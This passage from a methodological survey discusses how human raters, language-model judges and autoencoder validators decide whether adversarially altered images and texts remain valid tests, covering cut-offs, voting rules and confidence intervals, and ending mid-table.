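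*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of attacks on Tibetan, cites Adversarial GLUE for the more dramatic claim that around 90% of altered texts either changed the meaning or prevented annotators from agreeing unanimously. The stage-by-stage figures do not fit that description well. If the automatic stage passed 20–40% of the examples and filtering by people's answers then kept 30–50% of those, 6–20% survived overall. The total removed is therefore close to 90%, but the automatic stage removed most of those examples before anyone had judged them, and an example that fools one model but not another may be perfectly readable.

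Filtering makes the test set cleaner but less representative of the attacks. A low score on Adversarial GLUE is more likely to reflect genuine mistakes by the model, but the benchmark does not measure how often an unfiltered attack causes them.

### Longer passages and newer attacks

More recent studies have applied the same questions to other kinds of text. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a passage. They replaced Wikipedia passages with other versions from the articles' edit histories, rather than altering them with an attack, and kept a question only if its accepted answers still appeared somewhere in the new version.

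The original answer can remain in an edited passage but no longer be correct, so the researchers checked 210 cases in which an edit had made at least one model fail. Two annotators answered each question using only the edited passage, leaving the answer blank if they thought there was none, and a third settled disagreements. People could still find the correct answer in 86% of the cases.

A passage listed notable graduates of the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. Editors added more names, including a former chief operating officer of the bank. When asked for the chief executive, two language models had answered Corzine before the edit but named the chief operating officer after it. This was a genuine failure, because nothing about Corzine had changed.

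This method avoids having to define "the same meaning" for a whole passage. Editors may rewrite most of the passage as long as the answer to the question stays the same. But Wu and colleagues report no human score on the unedited passages, so some of the remaining 14% may be ordinary reading mistakes, as with Dyrmishi and colleagues' unaltered reviews.

Text length also affects whether people still recognize the original sentiment. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compared their own attack, LBA, with four others on film reviews and asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered reviews from each attack. For LBA, volunteers gave the original label 70.4% of the time on MR, where texts average 20 words, and 90.6% on IMDB, where they average 215. A long review usually repeats its opinion, so a reader can still recognize it after a few words change. A validity rate measured on short texts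 is therefore a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

Even a heavily rewritten text can keep its label. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) kept the first half of each text and had a language model write the rest. On a spam dataset, four people labelled 94% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 97% of the originals. On a dataset of sensitive information, the figures were 82% and 84%. The same people rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning at 3.82 and 3.84 out of 5 on the two datasets. Na and colleagues describe this as effectively preserving the meaning, but both ratings are below Morris and colleagues' cut-off of 4. The label results make sense, since an advertisement with a new ending is still spam, and they are stronger evidence than the meaning ratings.

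### When nobody checks every text

Tests of large language models often alter thousands of questions or instructions, too many for people to read, so some researchers check a sample. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) set a sample size of 381 for 38,692 altered programming tasks, enough to estimate an overall rate to within 5 percentage points. Most alterations preserved the meaning, but some that replaced words with synonyms or changed characters did not. The tasks came from 34 kinds of alteration, so the sample has about 11 tasks per kind on average, enough to notice a kind that usually fails but too few to estimate how often it fails.

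Other papers rely on the type of change to justify keeping the original labels. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) adds spelling and punctuation errors to text without adding, removing or reordering content words. It keeps the original labels and acknowledges that nobody verified them for each altered text. Assuming that the labels still apply is reasonable for light typing errors, but less safe as words get harder to read.

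*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares models' scores on questions before and after adding context that should not affect the answers. Across 26 models, the average change was close to zero. But the average would hide flawed additions if some gave away answers and others made questions misleading, since their effects would cancel out. The paper acknowledges that the check does not show that every individual change is acceptable. The check also relies on the models' behaviour to judge questions that are meant to test those models.

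### Language models as judges

A growing number of studies use a language model to judge whether each altered text is acceptable. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers prompt a model to reword an instruction without changing its intent, constraints, numbers or named entities. Because the rewording can still change the meaning, they use a second prompt to compare it strictly with the original and keep only the versions that receive a "YES".

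How far to trust that "YES" depends on what the researchers compared it with.

| Judge | What it decides | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in *LBA* | The label of an altered review | Ten volunteers, on different altered reviews | Average accuracy within about 4 points for every attack |
| Language model, in *Brittlebench* | Whether the text still has the information needed for the answer | Three expert annotators | 94.0% agreement |
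| GPT-4o, in *Brittlebench* | How well a paraphrase preserves meaning, on a 5-point scale | The rounded average of the three experts | κ = 0.678 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations* | Whether two texts mean the same | Two people, on 150 examples | κ = 0.680 and 0.639 |
| Automatic pipeline, in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* | Whether two questions ask exactly the same thing | Five people, who divided 1,072 pairs between them | 96.9–98.0% agreement |

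Percentages and κ are not comparable. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here, p_o is the share of cases in which the two judges agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model each independently accepted 95% of texts, they would still agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. An actual agreement of 94% would then give a κ of only 0.37. When nearly every text is acceptable, a judge that always answers "YES" has high raw agreement but never identifies an unacceptable text.

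This affects *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to the wording of questions. Its judge found only 5 failures in 2,400 altered questions, so about 99.8% kept the information needed to answer. But the judge and the experts disagreed on 6% of the cases both assessed, about thirty times the failure rate the judge reported. Most of the questions are probably fine, but the evidence cannot support a figure as precise as 99.8%.

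The best way to evaluate a model judge is to compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators judging whether two texts meant the same had a κ of 0.634 with each other, while the model had a κ of 0.680 with one and 0.639 with the other. The model agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is a fair substitute for a single annotator on this task. This doesn't show that its verdicts are correct, because the annotators themselves often disagreed.

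*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked people to judge only rewordings that its pipeline had kept. An agreement of about 97% therefore means that people rejected roughly 3% of the kept pairs, and it does not measure how many good rewordings the pipeline discarded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the same numbers of pairs for the same three datasets, also with five annotators, so the two papers probably describe one set of human judgements. The second paper adds a stricter filter that keeps a rewording only if GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 both accept it.

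*LBA* has a different weakness, which is that GPT-4o and the volunteers judged different altered texts. The volunteers' texts came from a run in which the attacks could query the classifier more often and so find smaller changes. For the team's own attack, GPT-4o and the volunteers averaged 66.2% and 70.4% on short reviews, and 91.9% and 90.6% on long ones, but these similar averages do not show that GPT-4o and a person would agree about any particular review. Guo and colleagues also measured GPT-4o on unaltered reviews, where it was right 91.5% of the time on short ones and 93.3% on long ones. The same subtraction as before gives excess errors for their attack of about 25 points on short reviews and less than 2 on long ones.

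A tester learns even less by asking a model to choose between two attacks' texts. In judging which text better preserved meaning, ChatGPT chose Na and colleagues' 95 times and a rival attack's 71 times. A model can prefer one bad paraphrase to another, so this result cannot show that either attack's texts are acceptable.

A model may also favor its own alterations when it judges them. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had four language models alter questions and their source passages, mostly to create questions that a model should refuse to answer. To be acceptable, a change had to introduce a particular flaw, such as a contradiction. Each model judged its own alterations and those of the other three. On one of the two benchmarks, models approved an average of 91.0% of their own alterations but 82.1% of the others'. Claude 4 Sonnet, however, was stricter on its own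 alterations than the other models were, approving 75.7% of them while the others approved 97.3%. Some pairs of judges barely agreed beyond chance, with a κ as low as 0.061.

Muhamed and colleagues responded by keeping an alteration only if all four models approved it. An expert then checked 180 of the approved alterations from each benchmark and accepted 93.1% on the single-passage benchmark and 88.3% on the multi-document one, so some alterations that all four models approved were still unacceptable to the expert.

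## Setting a cut-off where there is no sharp boundary

The tester has to use a panel's votes or ratings to decide whether each altered input counts as a valid test. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement on a new label, Morris and colleagues an average of 4 out of 5 for preserved meaning, and Fazlija and colleagues a difference in ratings of no more than 0.2. They had to choose these numbers because nothing in a picture or a sentence marks where one label stops and another begins. People's acceptance falls gradually as a change grows, people disagree about the same input, and their answers depend on how it is shown to them.

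### Acceptance falls gradually

Psychologists plot the share of correct answers against the strength of a stimulus and call the result a psychometric curve. For altered pictures, the curve starts near 100% and stays almost flat while the change is too weak to matter. It then falls, fastest in the middle, and flattens out again when the change is so strong that people can only guess.

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among 16 categories. When contrast fell from 100% to 1%, people's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 6%, the level expected from guessing. In a separate experiment, a small amount of noise lowered people's accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1% and that of the network VGG-16 from 89.9% to 44.0%. At that noise level, most of the network's extra errors are real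 mistakes wherever the tester sets the cut-off. The choice of cut-off matters more for stronger changes, when people also begin to misclassify the images.

A logistic function often fits such a curve. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) uses one to summarise how models respond to altered pictures, and takes its midpoint as the threshold. For people's accuracy a at strength s, one can write

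$$a(s) = g + \frac{a_0 - g}{1 + e^{k(s-m)}}$$

Here, a₀ is the upper level of the curve, g is the accuracy from guessing, m is the midpoint and k sets how steeply the curve falls. In an invented example with a₀ = 98%, g = 10%, m = 16 colour steps and k = 0.3, accuracy falls to 90% at 8.3 steps, 70% at 13.5 and 50% at 16.6. A tester who requires 90% accuracy therefore allows changes half as large as one who requires 50%. The fact that accuracy falls fastest at the midpoint is no reason to treat the midpoint as the limit of what is acceptable. With a steeper curve, at k = 2, the 90% and 50% limits would be 14.8 and 16.1 steps, so the choice of required accuracy would make little difference.

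The choice of scale for the strength of a change also matters. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that the same brightness setting can hide an object in a bright picture and reveal one in a dark picture. They therefore used an automatic estimate of how much visual information a change removes, from 0 for the original to 1 for a picture with none left. From about 70,000 answers by 7,718 participants, on pictures with 14 kinds of corruption, they drew curves of human performance over the whole range.

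A smooth curve for a group does not show that each person's judgement changes smoothly. Égré (2026) illustrates this in *Vagueness* with the word "tall". If the minimum height for "tall" varies around 180 cm, the chance that someone counts as tall rises smoothly with height, even though each minimum is a sharp cut-off. Because pictures vary too, an average acceptance of 70% could mean that seven people in ten accept every picture, or that everyone accepts seven pictures in ten. Telling these cases apart requires several votes on each picture.

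### More votes do not remove disagreement

People disagree even about unaltered images. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an average of 51 per image, from 2,571 people who had no time limit. Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 start from these images, so testers can use the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, to check how many people gave an image its CIFAR-10 label before any attack. If 45 of 51 people called the original image a horse, a fall to 42 of 51 after the attack is weak evidence that the attack changed anything.

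Peterson and colleagues treat this disagreement as information. Training networks on the full distribution of votes for each image, instead of a single label, raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar pictures. They compared these votes with other ways of softening the labels and attribute the gain to the pattern of human confusion. Disagreement caused only by careless clicks would be unlikely to improve accuracy in this way.

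Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, set out to make images of digits that people would disagree about. They guided an image generator with two classifiers, pushing one towards "3", say, and the other towards "7", so that the resulting digit lay between the two. After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing attention checks, they had 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. They counted an image as a successful split if it met this threshold and each intended digit received at least 10% of the answers. With about six answers per image, a single vote for the second digit was enough to reach 10%, so some splits may reflect one participant's mistake.

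Slips cannot explain all the disagreement, however, because some people consistently read ambiguous digits differently from others. Wei and colleagues adjusted a network to each participant's earlier answers and tested it on answers it had not seen. It predicted 241 of the 246 participants better than a network adjusted to the whole group, by about 5 percentage points on average. Researchers could measure such a split more precisely with more raters, but it would remain, and a different panel might vote differently.

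Researchers now often call this human label variation. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues that, in subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, a single aggregated label can present the majority's perspective as the truth. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses five votes per item to study disagreement about whether a text or picture supports a statement. Its overall results remained stable when the researchers removed one vote from every item. The verdict on a single item is less stable, because removing one vote from a 3–2 split can leave a tie.

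### Answers change with viewing conditions

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack changed colour values by up to 32 steps to make ten networks choose the wrong class. As a control, the researchers added the same change upside down, which kept its size but removed nearly all its effect on networks.

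People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane in a session about cats and dogs. People tended to choose the class the attack aimed for, so the change did more than make pictures harder to see.

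When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, people generally still gave the original label, with error rates of 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. An altered picture can therefore be acceptable when people have time to study it but not when they see it only briefly. Unlimited viewing is a sensible standard for a scan that a doctor will study, but less so for a road sign that a driver may have only a moment to read.

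Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for effects too small to change a label. In each of three further experiments, about 390 people compared two altered versions of one picture, with no time limit. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and people chose which looked more like a cat. Even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps, they chose the version altered towards "cat" 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that the alterations had not been designed for chose it 85.3% of the time. Yet people made few errors when they labelled single pictures altered by up to 16 steps.

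The effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* were far larger. The researchers showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. The changes had a Euclidean length of up to 30, which at this picture size is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 20 on a 255-step scale. When a robust network guided the changes, about 90% of answers no longer matched the seed's class. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. People could not answer "cannot tell", so some of the 90% may be guesses, but guessing cannot explain the 60%.

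Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how much these changes disrupted people, but the experiment did not test unlimited viewing.

The answer options also affect people's judgements. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that apparent agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended on the researchers' choice of images and answer options, and fell to near chance once they controlled for such factors. Comparison with a neighbouring item can also change a judgement. According to Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, people will call a 65-year-old "old" when comparing that age with one a day older, but "middle-aged" when comparing it with one a day younger. A tester should therefore show altered pictures in random order and report the viewing time and answer options along with any cut-off.

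### A chain of harmless steps

The sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle, explains why testers cannot find the boundary by checking ever smaller changes. In its usual form, one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap either (*Sorites Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997).

The same argument works with pictures. Take a photograph of a horse and one of a dog, both the same size. Move every colour value in the horse picture one step towards the corresponding value in the dog picture, and repeat. No two values differ by more than 255 steps, so after 255 rounds the horse picture has become the dog picture. The argument then runs:

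- Picture 0 shows a horse.
- If picture 0 shows a horse, so does picture 1.
- If picture 1 shows a horse, so does picture 2.
- The same holds for each later pair, up to pictures 254 and 255.
- Therefore, picture 255 shows a horse.

The first premise is true because picture 0 is the seed. Each of the others seems true because people can hardly see a one-step change, so they would not relabel a picture because of it. The argument uses only ordinary logic, but its conclusion is false, since picture 255 is the photograph of the dog. The same argument run backwards leads to the false conclusion that the original horse is a dog.

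The premises can seem true and still lead to a false conclusion, as we can see from how people label the pictures. If the share who say "horse" falls evenly from 100% to 0% along the chain, each step lowers it by about 0.4 percentage points. Near the middle, a study would need roughly 250,000 raters per picture to have a good chance of detecting that drop. A tester who checked every step with a panel of the usual size would therefore find no harmful change anywhere.

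The usual limit of 8/255 allows even bigger steps, and 32 of them can turn any picture into any other. If every change within that limit preserved the label of every possible picture, all pictures would have the same label. The assumption that such changes preserve the label can therefore hold only for seeds far enough from another class. A test generator that treats each accepted output as a new seed can reach a completely different picture without any single step exceeding the limit, so the tester should measure every change from the original seed.

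### Three ways to respond

Some philosophers hold the epistemic theory, which says that one of the premises is false. On this view, the chain has a last picture of a horse, but nobody can know which one it is. Testers can set a fixed cut-off, such as 70% agreement, without accepting this theory. A fixed rule is easy to repeat and gives a verdict on every input, but it separates inputs with 69% and 71% agreement while treating those with 71% and 100% the same.

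The line should depend on what mistakes cost, and Égré makes a similar point about the thresholds that classifiers use. Let q be the share of people who would still call the picture a horse. Suppose it costs c₁ to investigate a failure that a user would not consider one, and c₂ to miss a failure that a user would. Accepting the test has an expected cost of (1 − q)c₁ and rejecting it has an expected cost of qc₂, so the tester should accept when

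$$q > \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}$$

If missing a fault is four times as bad as investigating a false alarm, the cut-off is only 20%. Someone who wants to state publicly that a network fails would need a much higher cut-off.

Another option is to keep a *graded score*. This resembles the degree theory of truth, which Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists among the most popular theories. On that view, "this is a horse" can be partly true, and each premise in the chain falls slightly short of complete truth. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, turns k positive votes out of N into the score

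$$q = \frac{k+1}{N+2}$$

The extra 1 and 2 keep small panels from producing extreme scores. Three votes out of three give 0.8 instead of 1, and seven out of ten give 0.67. If a tester had 100 failures with seven votes out of ten each, the scores would add up to about 67 faults. A 70% cut-off would count all 100, and an 80% cut-off would count none.

Shen and colleagues avoid a cut-off by comparing the whole accuracy curves of people and the network. They take the area between the curves where people are more accurate, divide it by the total area under the human curve, and subtract the result from 1. If people average 80% over the range of alterations and the network is 20 points lower throughout, the score is 0.75. Guessing on pictures where people also have to guess does not lower the network's score.

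Graded scores do not settle every decision, because a developer who has to approve or block a release eventually needs a cut-off. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that metrics based on the spread of votes measure whether a model's probabilities match people's, not whether its decisions are good.

The remaining option is a *band of undecided cases*. Under supervaluationism, another theory of vagueness, a statement is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. A tester can apply this idea by choosing a range of reasonable cut-offs, say 50% to 90%. A picture passes if at least 90% of people keep the seed's label, fails if fewer than 50% do, and is otherwise undecided. This avoids forcing a verdict on a picture that has none, but the tester must still stipulate the ends of the band, and a wide band can leave few usable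 tests.

### How voting rules differ

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) compares annotators to voters and names plurality and majority voting as standard ways to combine their labels. Suppose ten people look at an altered picture of a horse, and seven say "horse" and three say "dog". The picture passes under a rule that requires the most votes, more than half the votes or at least 70% of them, but it fails if the rule requires 80%.

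Ten votes are also only a small sample of what people in general would say. For an observed share p̂ among n raters, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If seven out of ten people see a horse in a picture, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all people who would see one runs from about 40% to 89%, so the data fit a picture that most people would reject as well as one that nearly everyone would accept. If 28 out of 40 see a horse, the share is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 55% to 82%. The larger panel makes it fairly safe to say that most people see a horse, but it does not establish that at least 70% do.

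In the last column below, a picture passes if its whole interval is above 50%, fails if its whole interval is below 50%, and is otherwise undecided.

| Votes | Most votes | More than half | At least 70% | At least 80% | Interval and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 horse, 3 dog | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
| 28 horse, 12 dog | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 9 horse, 1 dog | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
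| 5 horse, 3 dog, 2 cannot tell | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Undecided |

The two "cannot tell" votes in the last row should stay in the total, because a person who cannot tell has not accepted the seed's label. If the tester dropped them, "horse" would have five votes out of eight and pass the majority rule.

Small panels also make a 70% rule unreliable. If 60% of all people would say "horse", a panel of ten still has a 38% chance of reaching 70% agreement on that label, and a panel of 40 has a 13% chance. A panel of ten would have to be unanimous for the whole confidence interval to lie above 70%. Even with 51 votes, the average in CIFAR-10H, the uncertainty is about 12 points either way when 70% agree.

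An interval can include the cut-off because there are too few votes or because people are evenly split. If the vote is 7–3, more raters will help. If 200 out of 400 people say "horse", the interval is already about 45% to 55%, and more raters would add little. The calculation also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose judgment matters. If the same three friends judge every picture, their shared habits affect every verdict, and this can't be detected from the interval for a single picture.

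Some methods give more weight to reliable raters. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* describes an influential method from 1979 that estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together, treating disagreement as a nuisance. This works well when some raters click carelessly. On borderline pictures, however, it could rate someone as less reliable for consistently seeing a dog that others miss.

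### Errors near the boundary

A network's mistake is less serious on a picture that people disagree about than on one that everybody recognises. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this difference with computer-drawn curves. The task was to say whether a curve crosses itself. A program can determine the true label, so they could recompute it after every change and estimate how far each curve was from the boundary between the classes.

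Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million curves, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Only 6% of ordinary curves were very close to the boundary, compared with 53% of those the network got wrong. Many of these curves had crossings that were hard to see, so they consider such errors excusable.

Most adversarial errors were not excusable in this sense. A pixel change that was very hard to spot lowered accuracy to 12.86%, and the misclassified curves were about as far from the boundary as ordinary curves. When the attack could change only the shape of the curve, accuracy stayed at 94.8% or higher, and the errors tended to be closer to the boundary. Training with random pixel noise had a similar effect, raising accuracy under the pixel attack to 92.84% and leaving errors mostly on difficult curves.

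A blurred boundary is therefore a poor general excuse for a network that fails under attack. But even the hardest curve either crosses itself or does not, whereas a photograph halfway between a horse and a dog may have no correct label. Kindermans and Staats also judged by eye, without a panel, how difficult the curves look to people. For photographs, the nearest substitute for distance from the boundary is the share of people who keep the seed's label. A failure on a picture that 40 out of 40 people call a horse is strong evidence of a fault, while a failure on one that divides them 22 to 18 is weak evidence.

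### Reporting several cut-offs

No single cut-off is correct, so testers should report their results under several. In this invented example, testers ran the same number of tests on two networks, and a large panel judged every altered picture on which either network failed.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded failures | 200 | 150 |
| Failures where at least 50% of people keep the label | 150 | 120 |
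| Failures where at least 70% keep it | 110 | 110 |
| Failures where at least 90% keep it | 60 | 90 |

Network A looks worse at a 50% cut-off, the two networks are equal at 70%, and B looks worse at 90%. Readers who saw only one of these rows would not learn that the ranking depends on the cut-off. If A had more failures in every row, readers could accept that it did worse without agreeing on a cut-off.

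The disputed failures in the table are those between the 50% and 90% cut-offs, 90 for network A and 30 for network B. Discarding them would make the verdicts look more certain than they are, and counting them all as faults or all as false alarms would hide the disagreement. *Rethinking Ground Truth* evaluates models separately on items that people agree about and items they disagree about, and robustness tests can do the same. The tester should also publish the votes for each input, including "cannot tell", so that readers with other purposes can apply their own cut-offs.

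## Replacing people with automatic validators

A test generator can produce thousands of altered inputs, so collecting votes on every one soon becomes too expensive. An automatic validator is a program that predicts whether people would accept an input. If its predictions are accurate, people need to check only a sample. Most validators in software testing measure how closely an input resembles the network's training data, but an input can differ from that data without confusing people.

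### Learning to reconstruct the training data

These validators usually rely on a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a mean and a variance for each number in a short list, called a latent vector. The decoder reconstructs the image from a latent vector drawn at random from the distributions these define. Training reduces the difference between the image and its reconstruction. It also keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution, which makes nearby latent vectors produce similar images.

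The autoencoder learns from the same data as the network under test, so it tends to rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. For an image x with N colour values and a reconstruction x′, a common measure of the error is

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The validator rejects x if e(x) is above a threshold θ.

Mean squared reconstruction error does not account for what the image shows. Suppose an autoencoder trained on MNIST, whose digits have black backgrounds, always returns a black background. Raising 600 background pixels from 0 to 0.3 leaves the digit easy to read but adds 600 × 0.3² / 784, or about 0.069, to the error. Failing to reproduce 20 white pixels adds only 20/784, or about 0.026, although changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a 3 into a 5 in Tramèr and colleagues' example.

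### Two ways to set the threshold

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, set the threshold with an anomaly set, a collection of images that clearly do not belong to the task. Other researchers call their validator DAIV. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, so the program can calculate how probable the original image is, given the reconstruction, and reject images with a low probability. The anomaly set was pictures of clothing for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures for house numbers. Dola and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

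$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of rejected images that are anomalies, and R is the share of anomalies that the validator rejects. The best F-measure was 0.99 for digits and 0.94 for house numbers.

These scores show that DAIV can distinguish digits from clothing, but a tester needs to know whether an altered digit is still readable. Dola and colleagues also replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, another model that estimates how typical an image is of the training data. It also scored 0.99 on digits and clothing, but it rejected every digit produced by DLFuzz, a generator that adds slight noise. The autoencoder had rejected 36% to 46% of these digits for three of the networks under test and less than 1% for the fourth. Two validators can therefore have the same score against an anomaly set and still classify most of the actual tests differently.

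SelfOracle needs no anomaly set. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced it to warn a self-driving car when its camera images no longer resemble those it learned from. The program fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the reconstruction errors of ordinary images. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate r, the share of ordinary images that the validator may wrongly reject, and the threshold is

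$$\theta = G^{-1}(1-r)$$

where G is the fitted cumulative distribution. In an example from that paper, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% then puts the threshold at about 0.065, and a rate of 0.01% raises it to about 0.086. The higher threshold protects more good inputs but also lets in more bad ones, and nothing in the calculation shows how many.

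### How the validators compared with people

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with human judgement on the output of five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, and DeepXplore can brighten, darken or cover parts of a picture. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, the generator from Dunn and colleagues, change the internal values of a model that produces images. DeepJanus redraws a digit as curves and moves their control points.

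Each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that made a network fail. Every generator except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to represent photographs, also produced 20 ImageNet pictures. Every test started from the class "5" or, for ImageNet, "pizza". Two people judged each picture, and 220 people took part in total. They chose a class or answered that the picture did not belong to the task, for example "Not a handwritten digit". The table covers only the pictures for which both people agreed on whether the picture belonged to the task.

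| Dataset and generator | People accepted | DAIV agreed with people | SelfOracle agreed with people | Accepted pictures that kept the seed's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits:** DeepXplore | 75 of 93 | 11% | 16% | 92% |
| DLFuzz | 99 of 99 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad | 96 of 96 | 98% | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 of 94 | 91% | 99% | 54% |
| DeepJanus | 96 of 96 | 96% | 100% | 93% |
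| **House numbers:** DeepXplore | 52 of 68 | 46% | 75% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 70 of 73 | 96% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 67 of 74 | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 61 of 75 | 80% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 46 of 76 | 39% | 38% | 9% |
| **ImageNet:** DeepXplore | 18 of 20 | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

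Riccio and Tonella report that the automatic validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, and they call this a good match. But people accepted 819 of the 914 pictures, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. Over all 914 pictures, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.09 for DAIV and 0.15 for SelfOracle.

People rejected 95 pictures. DAIV also rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle 29, mostly because they rejected nearly everything from one generator, DeepJanus, which produced black-and-white house numbers quite unlike the training photographs. DAIV rejected all 76 DeepJanus pictures and SelfOracle rejected 75, and both rejected all 46 that people could read. Of the 65 unacceptable pictures from other sources, DAIV rejected 10 and SelfOracle none.

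People recognised 75 of the DeepXplore digits, but DAIV rejected 65 of those and SelfOracle rejected 60. DeepXplore often left the background grey, which made the digits unlike any in MNIST but no harder to read. Both validators also accepted all 18 digits that people rejected. DeepXplore's lighting effect had turned some seeds almost completely black or white, and a nearly blank picture is probably easy to reconstruct.

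On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture, including four from Sinvad that were patchworks of unrelated parts in which neither assessor found a real-world object. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns many small visual features and can rebuild almost any picture from them. DAIV's anomaly set for ImageNet consisted of celebrity photographs, and the autoencoder rebuilt many of them well, so no threshold cleanly separated the celebrity photographs from ImageNet's.

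These results leave out the most difficult pictures. Riccio and Tonella discarded 134 of the 500 house numbers (27%) because the two assessors disagreed about them, and discarded half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures for the same reason. Testers most need predictions for these borderline cases. Discarding them also raises the acceptance rate. People accepted 81% of the remaining house numbers, but the rate falls to 73% if each discarded picture counts as half accepted.

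### Recognisable pictures with the wrong label

Even a perfect validator of this kind would not show whether a change preserves the label. If a generator turns a "5" into a convincing "1", the autoencoder should reconstruct it well, because the training data contains many ones. On average across the five generators, only 38% of the house numbers that people recognised kept the seed's label. Both validators accepted all 74 of Sinvad's house numbers in the table, and people recognised 67 of them, but only about six still showed a 5.

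For this reason, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) left out automatic validators in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* and relied on 364 human assessors, two for each picture. They compared three kinds of image generator: variational autoencoders, diffusion models, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The same search program varied each generator's latent vectors until the network under test returned a different class from the seed's.

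The table shows how many of the resulting failures a tester could use, meaning those where people recognised the picture and gave it the same label as the seed. It covers the larger of two starting sizes for the changes.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
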